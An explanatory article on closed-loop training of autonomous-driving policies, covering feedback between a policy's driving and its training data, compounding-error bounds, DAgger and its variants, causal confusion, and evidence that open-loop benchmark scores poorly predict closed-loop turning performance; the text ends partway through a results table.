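# Closed-loop training of driving models and the hazards of feedback between policy and data

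## What is closed-loop training of a driving model?

Closed-loop training teaches a model to drive using data that its own actions help produce. The model steers a car, usually a simulated one, and is trained on what it does in the situations its steering leads to. In open-loop training, which is more common, the model learns to predict what a human driver did in fixed recordings, and its predictions don't affect what it sees next. A typical recipe now uses open-loop training first and closed-loop training afterwards. Closed-loop training lets the model practise recovering from its own mistakes, but those mistakes can also end up in the data used to train the next version.

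### What a driving policy takes in and puts out

Engineers call the trained model a *policy*, a function from sensor readings to the car's next action. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual modern design, in which one network takes in camera images, a navigation command such as "turn left" and the car's own state, and outputs a trajectory, which is a path with timings.

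In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe one such policy, which they built on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model. It takes in eight pairs of camera frames spaced 0.2 seconds apart, the car's speed and acceleration, its last four positions, a turn command, and points along the route up to 72 metres ahead. It outputs eight future positions and headings covering the next 4 seconds, plus an estimate of the vehicle in front. Ten times a second, a separate software layer turns this plan into a reference path, and a controller steers the car along it. Then new frames arrive and the cycle starts again.

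In an invented example, a policy of this kind drives a car along a straight street, with 50 cm between its right-hand wheels and the kerb. The planned path bends very slightly to the right, and a few seconds later the car is 30 cm closer to the kerb than it should be. It has touched nothing, and a passenger might not notice. This example is enough to show how every loop in this section works.

### The same 30 cm in open-loop and closed-loop training

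Open-loop training starts from a set of $N$ recorded moments. Each pairs an observation $o_i$ with a target $y_i$, the path that an *expert* (a human driver or a stronger planner) took from there. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the policy $\pi_\theta$ match those targets as closely as possible on average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

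Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the policy's path and the expert's. Copying the expert this way is called *behaviour cloning*, and it is still the most common way to train policies that map sensor data to a trajectory, according to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026).

Suppose the policy's plan for one recorded moment ends 30 cm to the right of where the human went. The loss measures the 30 cm error, and training adjusts the weights slightly. In the next recorded moment it trains on, the car is again exactly where the human put it. The policy never trains on the view from 30 cm nearer the kerb, because no one drove there. This is open-loop training, which *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) defines as training in which the model takes no actions and learns passively from the expert's.

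In closed-loop training, the car's position after the 30 cm error becomes the starting point for the next plan. The simulator moves the car, renders the street from its new position, and runs the policy again to get another plan. Engineers call a stretch of driving produced this way a *rollout*, and they call data from the situations that the current policy brings about *on-policy* data. How to use a bad rollout is a design choice, and Gao and colleagues do two things. A "teacher" program with access to a map computes a recovery path that returns the car to its proper line in 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds, whichever is the shortest time that keeps sideways acceleration within 4 m/s². They also penalise any plan that brings the car's body within 0.3 metres of a road edge, by the amount $\max(0,\ 0.3 - d)$, where $d$ is the clearance in metres. At 50 cm from the kerb the penalty is zero. After the drift,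 with 20 cm left, it is 0.1 and pushes the plan away from the kerb. The researchers let the penalty act only on the sideways part of the plan, so the policy cannot reduce it by slowing down.

Closed-loop training includes more than this one method. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* (Karkus, Igl and colleagues, 2025) classifies the methods by the source of the actions (the policy itself or an artificially perturbed human recording), the source of the response (the real world, a conventional simulator or a learned one), and the training objective (agreement with an expert, a reward, or a mixture).

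The phrase "closed loop" also describes tests. A developer can train a policy entirely on recordings and then test it in closed loop. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that an open-loop test scores a policy in the expert's situations, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations the policy itself creates. The two tests can give opposite results. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), further open-loop training of a driving model called AutoVLA raised its pedestrian collision rate in closed-loop tests from 0.356 to 0.749. Closed-loop training then lowered the rate to 0.123 and raised the share of safe passages to 0.785, from 0.595 for the original model.

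Open-loop training can improve driving. On the 433 simulated scenes that Gao and colleagues used for development, the original openpilot model scored zero in 247, mostly by leaving the road or the route. Further training on human recordings alone cut that to 91, and closed-loop training cut it to about 35. Part of the first drop occurred because the original model could not take in a route and could not turn at intersections. The researchers also chose their training recipe using these same scenes, which makes the final figure optimistic, though a version of the policy came third on the private leaderboard of the competition they entered.

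### Where behaviour turns into data

The drift towards the kerb can reach the training data by several routes, and they run at very different speeds.

The fastest feedback loop takes a tenth of a second. The car moves, so the next camera frame shows a nearer kerb, and the policy plans from that frame. This happens whenever a policy drives a car, however the policy was trained. Yang and colleagues give almost the same example, in which a small lane-centring deviation builds up until the vehicle leaves the drivable area.

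Training in simulation uses such moments to update the policy's weights. The policy drives, a teacher or a scoring rule evaluates the drive, training updates the policy, and the new policy drives again. This cycle is the *simulation loop*, and one pass through it is a *training round*. Gao and colleagues ran five rounds, the first in 1,031 scenes and the other four in 719. They kept the samples from every round, so later policies also trained on states that the early, clumsy policies had reached. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) generates the street with a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what the sensors would show after a given action. The developers train the policy inside it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more frequent the more *reward* they earn. The reward is a number meant to represent good driving.

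Once a developer releases a policy, its driving also affects the data used to train later versions, though this feedback is slower. Cars with human drivers record streets as humans drive them. If the policy drives instead and tends to drift towards the kerb on narrow streets, the logs from those streets show a car 20 cm from the kerb, and the developer no longer receives logs of the same streets from the normal position. Developers select from the logs that the released version produces, train the next version on them and send it out to the cars. This larger cycle is the *fleet loop*.

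Other road users add to it, because they respond to what the car does. A cyclist who would have passed between the car and the kerb finds the gap too small and goes round the other side. The log then shows a cyclist overtaking on the left, but not that the policy was the reason. Many simulations leave out these reactions. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. In its August 2026 post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the driverless-taxi company Waymo likens that kind of simulation to stepping into a video replay and says that traffic in its own closed-loop simulator reacts to the car.

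### The fleet loop as an update

Let $D_k$ be the training data at round $k$ and $\pi_k$ the policy then on the road. Write $L(\pi_k)$ for the logs that the fleet produces under that policy, and $S$ for the step that selects some of them and attaches training targets. Then

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup S\big(L(\pi_k)\big), \qquad \pi_{k+1} = \mathrm{Train}(D_{k+1}).$$

The next data set is the old one plus a selected part of what the current policy produced, and the next policy comes from training on it. Unrolling the first equation back to the original recordings $D_0$ gives

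$$D_{k+1} = D_0 \cup S\big(L(\pi_0)\big) \cup \dots \cup S\big(L(\pi_k)\big),$$

so each version learns from the driving of all its predecessors. If $D_0$ is human driving and nobody adds to it, its share of the total falls with every round.

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the loop in nearly this form for robots in general and adds an acceptance step. The new policy replaces the old one only if it does better in closed loop on a *held-out test set*, meaning scenarios never used in training. Some versions also replace the union with a merge. In *DriveFoundry* (2026), from the car maker Xiaomi EV, the merge replaces old annotations that reviewers have since corrected, so wrong targets can be removed, whereas a plain union would keep them permanently. Each update trains on the corrections together with a sample of earlier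 data, which helps preserve the model's existing abilities.

An error can enter at any term. The table follows the drifting car through them.

| Term | What happens there | How the 30 cm drift could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_k$ | The released policy drives | The car drifts on narrow streets, so logs from the normal position become rare |
| $L$ | The fleet records its drives and the reactions of others | Cyclists avoid the narrowed gap, and the street looks as if nobody rides along its kerb |
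| $S$, selection | A rule decides which logs to keep | The rule looks for hard braking and for *interventions*, where a human takes over; the drift causes neither |
| $S$, targets | Each kept log gets a "correct" path | The target is the path the car really took, so the drift becomes something to copy |
| Train | Weights change, perhaps with simulated practice | The reward counts only contact with the kerb, so 20 cm scores as well as 50 cm |
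| Acceptance | The new policy faces a test | The test set has no narrow streets |

A log of a policy's mistake can help or harm training, depending largely on the target attached to it. In the row on targets, for example, the model can learn recovery from the same recording if the attached path leads back to the proper line.

### Waymo's account of its two loops

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 company post by Waymo, describes both loops in use. In Waymo's system, the Driver is the policy, the Simulator provides the virtual streets where the policy practices, and the Critic is a model that automatically evaluates driving.

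In the inner loop, the Driver acts in the Simulator, receives rewards or penalties, and improves by reinforcement learning. The outer loop begins when the Critic flags poor driving in the logs of fleet cars that had no human driver. Waymo then generates better behaviour for those events, adds it to the training data, and runs the retrained Driver in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether the fix worked. Waymo releases the retrained Driver only after confirming, through its safety framework, the absence of unreasonable risk. The August 2026 post adds that complaints and comments from riders and communities also help to find cases, and that the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones.

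On this account, Waymo does more than train the Driver to copy its logs. For the car near the kerb, the Critic would have to flag a pass at 20 cm even though nothing visibly went wrong. Waymo would then generate a version in which the car keeps its distance, and train the next Driver on that. The method therefore depends heavily on the Critic, and Waymo writes that without a good one the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo also says that it adapts the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic from a single large model, so their blind spots may overlap. Neither post reports how often the Critic misses a fault, though both describe a separate onboard validation layer that checks every planned trajectory before the car follows it.

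The outer loop has become the main source of Waymo's driving data. The company historically relied on manual driving to train its policy, but it says its fully autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage.

This account comes from Waymo itself, and no outside body confirms it in these sources. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* notes that the standards Waymo urges on the industry also favour a company with a long head start and a large store of road data. The academic survey *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the outer loop much as Waymo does, but doesn't test the claim. The car maker Rivian also describes such a loop. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), its customers' cars upload "important, interesting events", and Rivian trains on them and sends the resulting model back over the air.

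### Retraining between releases, or learning on the road

Companies that describe their fleets as learning can make it sound as if a car changes its own weights as it drives. Elon Musk encouraged that impression when he launched Tesla's Autopilot. Fortune (2015) quoted him as saying, "When one car learns something, they all learn it." Motional, a robotaxi developer, similarly writes of a fleet that grows safer with every mile.

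The more detailed accounts instead describe offline training. Waymo retrains, simulates and reviews before each release, and Rivian distributes finished models by update. Xiaomi EV's *DriveFoundry* is the most explicit. Its system learns from failures offline, and on the road it only decides how much computation to spend on each decision. Waymo's posts never state outright that the weights stay fixed during a drive, but a review before every release would make little sense if they changed. None of these developers claims that its cars retrain themselves in traffic.

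When a model is retrained only between releases, every car on a given version has the same tendency to drift until the next version arrives. But engineers can examine a fixed policy before it reaches the road, whereas a car that updated its weights while driving would soon be running a policy no one had tested. A car with fixed weights can still behave differently on two passes along the same kerb, because its plan depends on its recent camera frames, speed and stored route. This memory within a drive doesn't change the policy.

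## Why do errors grow when a model drives from copied behaviour?

A policy with fixed weights can turn a small error into a large one within a single drive, and the first reason is geometry. If a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and points 0.5 degrees to the right of its lane, it moves sideways by 20 × sin 0.5°, or about 0.17 m, each second. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side, so it reaches the line in about five seconds.

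Human drivers constantly make errors of this size and correct them without noticing. Whether a policy does the same depends on what it learned from similar views. After two seconds the car is 35 cm off centre and still pointing outwards. As with the car that drifted towards the kerb, human recordings contain few views from there, and hardly any from 80 cm off centre with the car heading for the verge.

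Engineers use the term *covariate shift* for the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it drives ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). The policy's own steering produces this shift, whereas in many other uses of machine learning it comes from an outside change, such as a new camera.

### How the cost can grow with the square of the driving time

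Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Divide a drive into $T$ steps and charge the policy up to 1 for each step that goes wrong. Suppose that, in the situations the expert met, the policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. Now assume the worst, which is that after its first mistake the policy never finds its way back and every remaining step counts as an error. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$, and it happens with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. Adding up all the steps gives

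$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)\;=\;\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,T^2\varepsilon .$$

A policy that plans ten times a second and drives for one minute takes $T = 600$ steps. If it errs once in 100,000 steps, the sum comes to about 1.8 expected steps in error per drive. About 994 drives in 1,000 have no errors, while in the other six the policy first errs halfway through, on average, and stays in error for the remaining 300 steps.

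If the policy instead corrects every error within 20 steps (two seconds), the expected number is at most 600 × 0.00001 × 20 = 0.12, a fifteenth of the earlier figure. The gap widens with time, and over a two-minute drive the expected number is about 7.2 without correction and at most 0.24 with it.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state both cases as theorems. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a drive under the policy and $J(\pi^*)$ for the same under the expert. The first theorem restates the 2010 result, with a looser constant than the sum above:

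$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon .$$

The second replaces one factor $T$ by a number $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards:

$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon .$$

With $u = 20$, this again gives 0.12. If even the expert could not recover, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the second bound is then no better than the first.

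The symbol $\varepsilon$ has a different meaning in each formula. In the first, it is the error rate in situations the expert encounters, which a developer can measure on human recordings kept out of training. In the second, it is the error rate in situations the policy itself brings about, which can't be measured from human recordings. The linear bound therefore gives little assurance to a developer who has only trained and tested in open loop. It is the main theoretical argument for training on the policy's own driving.

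The quadratic bound is a ceiling, and some problems reach it up to a constant factor. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training it receives the correct previous item, and in use it receives its own last prediction. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2},$$

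which for 600 steps and one error in 100,000 again comes to 1.8. The formula describes a chain in which one slip makes everything after it wrong, until a second slip happens to put it right.

Mistakes are usually easier to recover from in a car than in that chain, and the bound can't be used to predict how often a given policy will crash. The bound also assumes that each action either is a mistake or isn't. A policy that outputs a steering angle never matches the human exactly, so someone has to decide how large a difference counts as a mistake.

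### When copying is good enough, and when it is much worse

Plain behaviour cloning often works better than the quadratic bound suggests. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), some of them at the self-driving company Aurora, tried to explain why in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. Their answer depends on whether the policy can represent the expert's driving and whether the expert ever visited the situations the policy ends up in.

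When the policy can represent the expert's behaviour, more data pushes $\varepsilon$ towards zero, so the error stays small even when multiplied by $T^2$. Spencer and colleagues call this the easy regime. They found that all the benchmarks then common in imitation research belonged to it, so good results on them are weak evidence about driving. In the hard regime, the policy can't copy the expert perfectly and also reaches situations the expert never visited. Quadratic growth in error is then unavoidable unless someone asks the expert what to do in those situations.

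Between the two lies what they call the Goldilocks regime. The copy is imperfect, but the expert visited every situation at least occasionally. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which any situation is more common in the policy's driving than in the expert's. The extra cost of behaviour cloning is then at most

$$\min\big(T\,C\,u\,\varepsilon,\ T^2\varepsilon\big).$$

With $T = 600$ and $u = 20$ as before, the first term is smaller as long as $C$ stays below 30. Small drifts on a straight road probably meet that condition, since human drivers wander too, but a car 80 cm off its line and pointing at the verge probably doesn't.

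*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a policy that drove alone for hours without a collision, making 1,200 decisions a minute. Kieto observed this result but did not measure it. The policy was a small network of 1.36 million parameters, trained on about 3.3 hours of driving by the autopilot of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The conditions helped a good deal. There was no other traffic, and at every step the policy received points along the lane centre, which the simulator computed from its map and the car's true position. The demonstrations began up to 3 degrees and 25 cm off the proper line, so the training data already included some recoveries, although Kieto had varied the starts for other reasons.

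*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) examines how much the length of the task matters for behaviour cloning, a question theorists have not settled. The most discouraging result for steering is in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025). They consider stable systems, in which the effect of any push dies away exponentially, and an expert whose actions vary smoothly with the situation. They prove that even then, a smooth and deterministic imitator has an error in use that is exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its error on the expert's data. For example, an error that grows by 5 per cent a step is about 19 times larger after 60 steps, or six seconds at ten plans a second.

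Errors can grow even if the car is stable to begin with, because training on recordings determines how the policy steers on the expert's line, but not how its steering changes when the car is 10 cm to the side. If the policy steers slightly the wrong way there, it can make the car unstable.

The theorem covers every algorithm that learns only from expert data, but it has exceptions, including policies whose output jumps, depends on more than the current state, or is random to a degree that varies with the situation, and expert data that is sufficiently spread out. Simchowitz and colleagues think these exceptions help explain why robotics has moved to policies that commit to several actions at once, and to diffusion policies, which generate an action from random noise. Many driving policies now have one or both of these features, so the theorem doesn't establish whether they are safe.

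### Copying the last action

A policy can have one error of this kind and still score very well on recordings. Spencer and colleagues illustrate it with a car approaching a yellow light. A human driver brakes because of the light and keeps braking for several seconds. In the recording, braking at one moment therefore predicts braking at the next almost perfectly, and a policy that receives its own previous action as an input can fit the data by repeating that action.

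Suppose the recorded driver switches between braking and not braking once every five seconds, and the policy decides ten times a second. Repeating the last action is then correct in 49 steps out of 50, which gives 98 per cent accuracy without using the camera. On the road, a car following this rule would never brake if it set off without braking, and would never release the brake once it was on.

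During training, the previous action in the policy's input always comes from the human driver. If the policy misses the moment to brake, the next recorded step still shows the car braking, so the error goes no further. When the policy drives, its own output at one step becomes its input at the next, so a wrong decision becomes evidence for repeating it. This is the same chain of errors as in Kääriäinen's example. The feedback can occur within a single drive, without retraining or a fleet.

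Researchers call this the *copycat problem* or the inertia problem. It is a form of *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanied the expert's action but didn't cause it. Removing the previous action from the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because the car's speed carries much of the same information. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an openly published training recipe from the research group KE:SAI, describes the usual symptom, a policy that keeps its speed and brakes too late when the car in front slows down. The policy learns to do this because most recorded driving is uneventful, so the current speed explains most of the future speed.

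De Haan and colleagues (2019) argued that the policy misidentifies what caused the expert's actions, citing as evidence that it drives worse when given more information. Spencer and colleagues reply that the policy in those experiments could observe every relevant variable, so it would have learned the right rule from unlimited data covering every situation. They attribute the failure to covariate shift, made worse by feedback. But they accept the causal explanation when the expert reacts to something the policy can't observe, such as a siren that makes the driver brake when the car has only cameras. More and broader recordings should help with covariate shift, but they can't be enough when the policy lacks information the expert used.

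KE:SAI's recipe counters the shortcut by controlling when the policy receives the inputs that encourage it. The network first learns to recognise roads and objects from camera images alone, then learns to plan with the car's speed as an extra input. It receives target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the route only in the last stage. These points can encourage a second shortcut, because policies tend to steer towards them even when one lies off the road. Even in the last stage, the developers remove each point with a probability of 91 per cent, so all three are missing in about 75 per cent of the training samples (0.91³) and the policy has to find its way from the images.

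With the same amount of computing, this order worked better than supplying target points from the start. The planner is also a diffusion model, because at a fork a policy trained to minimise its average error tends to plan a path between the two roads, whereas a diffusion planner can pick one. This reason is unrelated to the theorem on continuous actions. The group trained the policy on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, with no closed-loop training, and released a log of more than 50 experiments, including the failed ones, which most reports in the field leave out.

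### What open-loop scores miss

The theory predicts policies that score well on recordings but drive badly, and researchers have repeatedly found them. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) used nuPlan, a large data set of real driving, and concluded that forecasting the human's path over a long horizon and planning precisely over a short one are "fundamentally misaligned" tasks.

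Open-loop scores still partly predict closed-loop results. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the best existing open-loop test had an R² of 0.7 with closed-loop results, accounting for about 70 per cent of their variation. A new test reached 0.8 by also scoring the policy on synthetic views from nearby positions, headings and speeds. This level of correlation may be enough to tell strong policies from weak ones, but it is much less useful for ranking policies at the top of a leaderboard, where scores are a few points apart.

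The most detailed recent evidence comes from *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six released policies and one of the team's own on ordinary right-angle turns at junctions. The 269 turns came from three simulators that rebuild real streets from recorded drives: 57 from AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM. The policies drove each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts. A policy failed a turn if it left the road, caused a collision, stalled, missed the turn or never reached the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light did not count as a failure.

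The comparison used NAVSIM, the leading open-loop benchmark, which scores a four-second plan made from one recorded moment. Its second version also scores plans made from views rendered in advance, near where the human driver was four seconds later. Neither version shows the policy a view that its own plan led to.

| Policy | NAVSIM v2 score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
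|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| KE:SAI's policy | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Replay of the human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

These four policies succeeded in 86 to 95 per cent of NAVSIM's own turning samples, under a stricter rule. Their ranking on AlpaSim is the exact reverse of their ranking on NAVSIM, but this is less striking given that KE:SAI's developers trained it partly on AlpaSim's training scenes and reported its results there. Policies generally did best on the simulator their developers had used, passing 64 per cent of turns there against 36 per cent elsewhere. The HUGSIM turns come from only 22 places, too few to resolve most differences between policies there. The human row is a replay that can't react to traffic, so it isn't a fair test of a human driver. These limitations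 don't come close to explaining the gap between roughly 90 per cent on NAVSIM and the other figures, which range from 9 to 68 per cent.

Part of the explanation is that NAVSIM's turns require little decision-making. In about half of the samples, the car is already turning, and every policy continues the turn in at least 99 per cent of these. At the start of a turn, a plan that goes straight on rarely leaves the road within four seconds, so it scores almost as well as one that turns. Gao and colleagues found that the version of KE:SAI's policy without target points scored less than half a point lower on NAVSIM than the version with them, but passed 7, 19 and 29 percentage points fewer turns in the simulators.

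Two of the policies show causal confusion. WA-JEPA receives a command to turn left, turn right or go straight, but at T-junctions, switching the command from left to right moved the end of its plan by less than one degree. In 78 per cent of the turns in its training data, the car's past motion already indicated the turn, and the images indicated most of the rest, so the policy did not have to use the command in training.

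DrivoR follows its command mainly at low speed, like that of a human driver who has already slowed for the turn. In a test on 110 turns it had missed, DrivoR received a false speed reading of 2 m/s while the car kept its real speed. It then turned in 63 cases and passed in 33. Raising the reading by as much as it had been lowered produced one pass.

The other main finding in *LaWanle* only partly supports the usual account of how small errors grow. When KE:SAI's policy planned from the human driver's positions, 2 to 3 per cent of its plans inside a junction strayed more than a metre from the human's path. When it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving, 12 per cent did. So covariate shift was measurable. But cars were not unusually far from familiar positions when they began to fail. At the first wrong plan of a failed turn, they were typically 0.2 to 0.5 metres from the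 human's path, closer than the 0.8 metres or so typical of turns without incident.

Rotating the car slightly caused more failures than moving it sideways. The researchers tested each policy on turns it normally passed, rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entry to the junction. KE:SAI's policy failed 3 of 17 turns, their own failed 5 of 27, and WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44. The first two failed only when the car was rotated into the turn, and WA-JEPA only when it was rotated outwards. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs.

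They also tried the opposite experiment on failed turns, rotating each plan just enough to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of 71 turns, while rotations of the same size in random directions rescued 3. No real policy could apply this correction, since it requires knowing the human's path. The counts are small and cover only a few policies, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

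The same policies handle such errors well enough on straight road. On Odyssey, KE:SAI's policy, WA-JEPA, DrivoR and the researchers' own policy completed 87 to 91 per cent of straight stretches but only 33 to 56 per cent of turns. On a straight road, the policy corrects a heading error within the 20 steps of the earlier calculation, but in a junction the car often leaves the road first. Gao and colleagues could not establish why the correction in junctions is not enough. They tested late turn commands, inaccurate route points, infrequent replanning and flaws in the rendered images, but none accounted for the failures. Entering the junction too fast remains a possible cause.

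## How do developers train on the model's own driving?

A policy that has seen only the positions human drivers reached must also learn what to do from the positions it reaches itself. Developers can teach this in four main ways. They can shift human recordings sideways, have an expert correct the policy's driving, hold the policy close to a human recording and train on the resulting drive, or score the driving and make high-scoring actions more likely. The table compares these methods on the three axes used in the survey by Karkus, Igl and colleagues, and also lists what each method adds to the training data.

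| Method | Who acts | What responds | Training aims to | What enters the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed demonstrations | A human, whose recorded position the developer shifts | Nothing beyond the altered view | Match the human's path | Views from shifted positions, with the path the human took |
| DAgger | The policy, with the expert sometimes taking over | Usually a simulator | Match the expert | States the policy reached, with the expert's answer |
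| Guided rollouts | The policy, held near a human recording | A simulator | Match the guided drive or the human's path | States near the recording, with an action that stays close to it |
| Reinforcement learning | The policy | A conventional or learned simulator | Maximise a reward | The policy's driving, with a score |

### Shifting human recordings

The simplest method doesn't require the policy to drive. A developer takes a recorded frame, changes the view as if the car were 30 cm nearer the kerb or pointed two degrees towards it, and keeps the human driver's path as the target. From the shifted position, following that path means steering back to where the human drove, so the policy is trained to correct an error that the human didn't make.

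When Gao and colleagues adapted openpilot, they included 70,000 such samples, with sideways shifts of up to 1 metre and heading errors of a few degrees. They scored each policy from 0 to 1 on their 433 development scenes. A scene scores zero if the policy causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from the route, and otherwise the score depends on progress. Leaving the shifted samples out of the final training lowered the average score by 0.063, even though about 314,000 samples from the policy's own driving stayed in. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that this is because the shifts surround every recorded frame, whereas the policy's own driving covers only the places where some earlier version went.

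The drawback is that the developer has to guess which errors the policy will make. Moving the car's pose artificially, as the 2018 driving model ChauffeurNet did, can also create states that no real car could get into (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026, *Rectify, Don't Regret*).

### DAgger: an expert labels the policy's driving

Ross and colleagues proposed an alternative in the same paper as the two bounds on growing error. Their algorithm, Dataset Aggregation or DAgger, lets the policy make its own errors and asks the expert what to do about them:

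1. Record the expert's driving as the data set $D$ and train a first policy $\hat\pi_1$ on it.
2. In round $i$, let $\hat\pi_i$ drive. The expert may take the controls for a random share $\beta_i$ of the steps, which shrinks from round to round.
3. For every state along the way, record the action the expert would have chosen there.
4. Add these pairs of state and action to $D$ and keep all the earlier ones.
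5. Train $\hat\pi_{i+1}$ on the whole of $D$ and return to step 2.
6. After $N$ rounds, keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

If the policy lets the car drift to 20 cm from the kerb, developers add the view from there to the data, labelled with the expert's correction, which is to steer left. The car can keep drifting instead of making that correction, and the expert then labels the next, worse position too.

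For the best of the $N$ policies, the algorithm comes with the guarantee

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $J$, $u$ and $T$ mean what they did before and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the drive. The new quantity $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on all the states visited in the $N$ rounds. The cost therefore grows linearly with driving time. The earlier linear bound depended on an error rate that human recordings can't reveal. Here the expert has labelled the states in question, so the developer can estimate the error from the training data.

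The proof treats training as a repeated game. In each round the policy encounters new states, and those it handles badly are added to the data for the next round. If the training procedure is "no-regret", its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. At least one policy in the sequence must then do about that well on the states its own driving leads to.

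The guarantee requires on the order of $uT$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. With the earlier values of $u = 20$ and $T = 600$, that is about 12,000 rounds, but Gao and colleagues ran five. The no-regret argument also assumes a convex loss, and a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights. For driving models, then, the theorem is a reason to try the method, but the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

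Gao and colleagues' experiment is a good one because they removed components one at a time. Training on human recordings alone brought their policy to a score of about 0.77, and five closed-loop rounds added 0.142. Most of that gain came in the first two rounds, while the last three together added 0.027 and the final round made no measurable difference. When they left the teacher's recovery paths out of the final training, the score fell by 0.117 and the policy failed in the same ways as the one trained only on human recordings. The final training took about one hour on a single graphics card, and the whole chain of rollouts and training took about 36 hours.

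The policy improved only in what the teacher corrected. The teacher's paths could bring the car back to its line but never slow it down, and 15 scenes had a front collision both before and after closed-loop training. In 31 of the 35 front collisions for which the researchers knew the human's timing, the policy was ahead of the human, by a median of 2 seconds. The researchers note that the teacher's own pace rule, which speeds up a lagging car, may have contributed. The car avoids hitting the vehicle in front because of a hand-written rule that uses the original model's estimate of that vehicle. Without the rule, the number of scenes with a front collision rose from 15 to 76.

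### When the expert's answer ends in a crash

DAgger assumes that the expert knows what to do in the states the policy reaches. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) tests that assumption on SimLingo, a camera-based policy that drives in the CARLA simulator. The paper first compares SimLingo's training data with its own driving by *time to collision*, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if they carried on as predicted. Moments with a low time to collision are rare in the training data and much more common when SimLingo drives. The paper plots the two distributions without giving a summary figure, but the effect is visible in SimLingo's failures, since 53 of the 68 failed routes analysed involved a collision.

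They then examined the moments just before a collision, which ought to make the most useful training examples. Their expert, PDM-Lite, is a rule-based planner that reads the positions of all vehicles directly from the simulator and drives almost perfectly on the benchmark they used. For 9,565 moments in the two seconds before a collision, they used PDM-Lite to generate a plan and simulated the car following it. The car still crashed in 29.6 per cent of all cases and in 43.2 per cent of those from the final second. After PDM-Lite had taken the controls, the share was only 0.5 per cent.

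Nearly a third of the "correct answers" in that window would have taught the policy to crash. PDM-Lite drives well because it seldom gets into such situations. It follows a route computed in advance and responds to danger by braking fully, which is too late if the policy has already turned into another car's path. It also reacts to vehicles outside the view of SimLingo's single front camera, so the policy can't learn those reactions.

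RoG-DAgger changes the expert in three ways:

- If braking won't prevent the collision, the expert also tries paths shifted sideways in steps of 20 cm, up to 3 metres. Inside junctions it tries lower speeds as well as a full stop. It keeps a plan only if a short simulation of the plan ends without a collision.
- In some runs, the expert takes over just before the last moment at which such a plan exists. If it took over earlier, the policy would never reach the dangerous states, and if it took over later, there would be nothing useful to demonstrate.
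- The expert ignores vehicles outside the policy's field of view. The researchers also discard examples from before a collision if the policy could not have seen the other vehicle.

They collected about 51,000 samples and mixed them with the original training data at a ratio of three new samples to one old. The results below are from Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes. The driving score combines progress and infraction penalties on a scale of 0 to 100.

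| Training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, as the researchers retrained it | 86.6 | 66.4% |
| Ordinary DAgger with PDM-Lite as expert | 87.9 | 66.7% |
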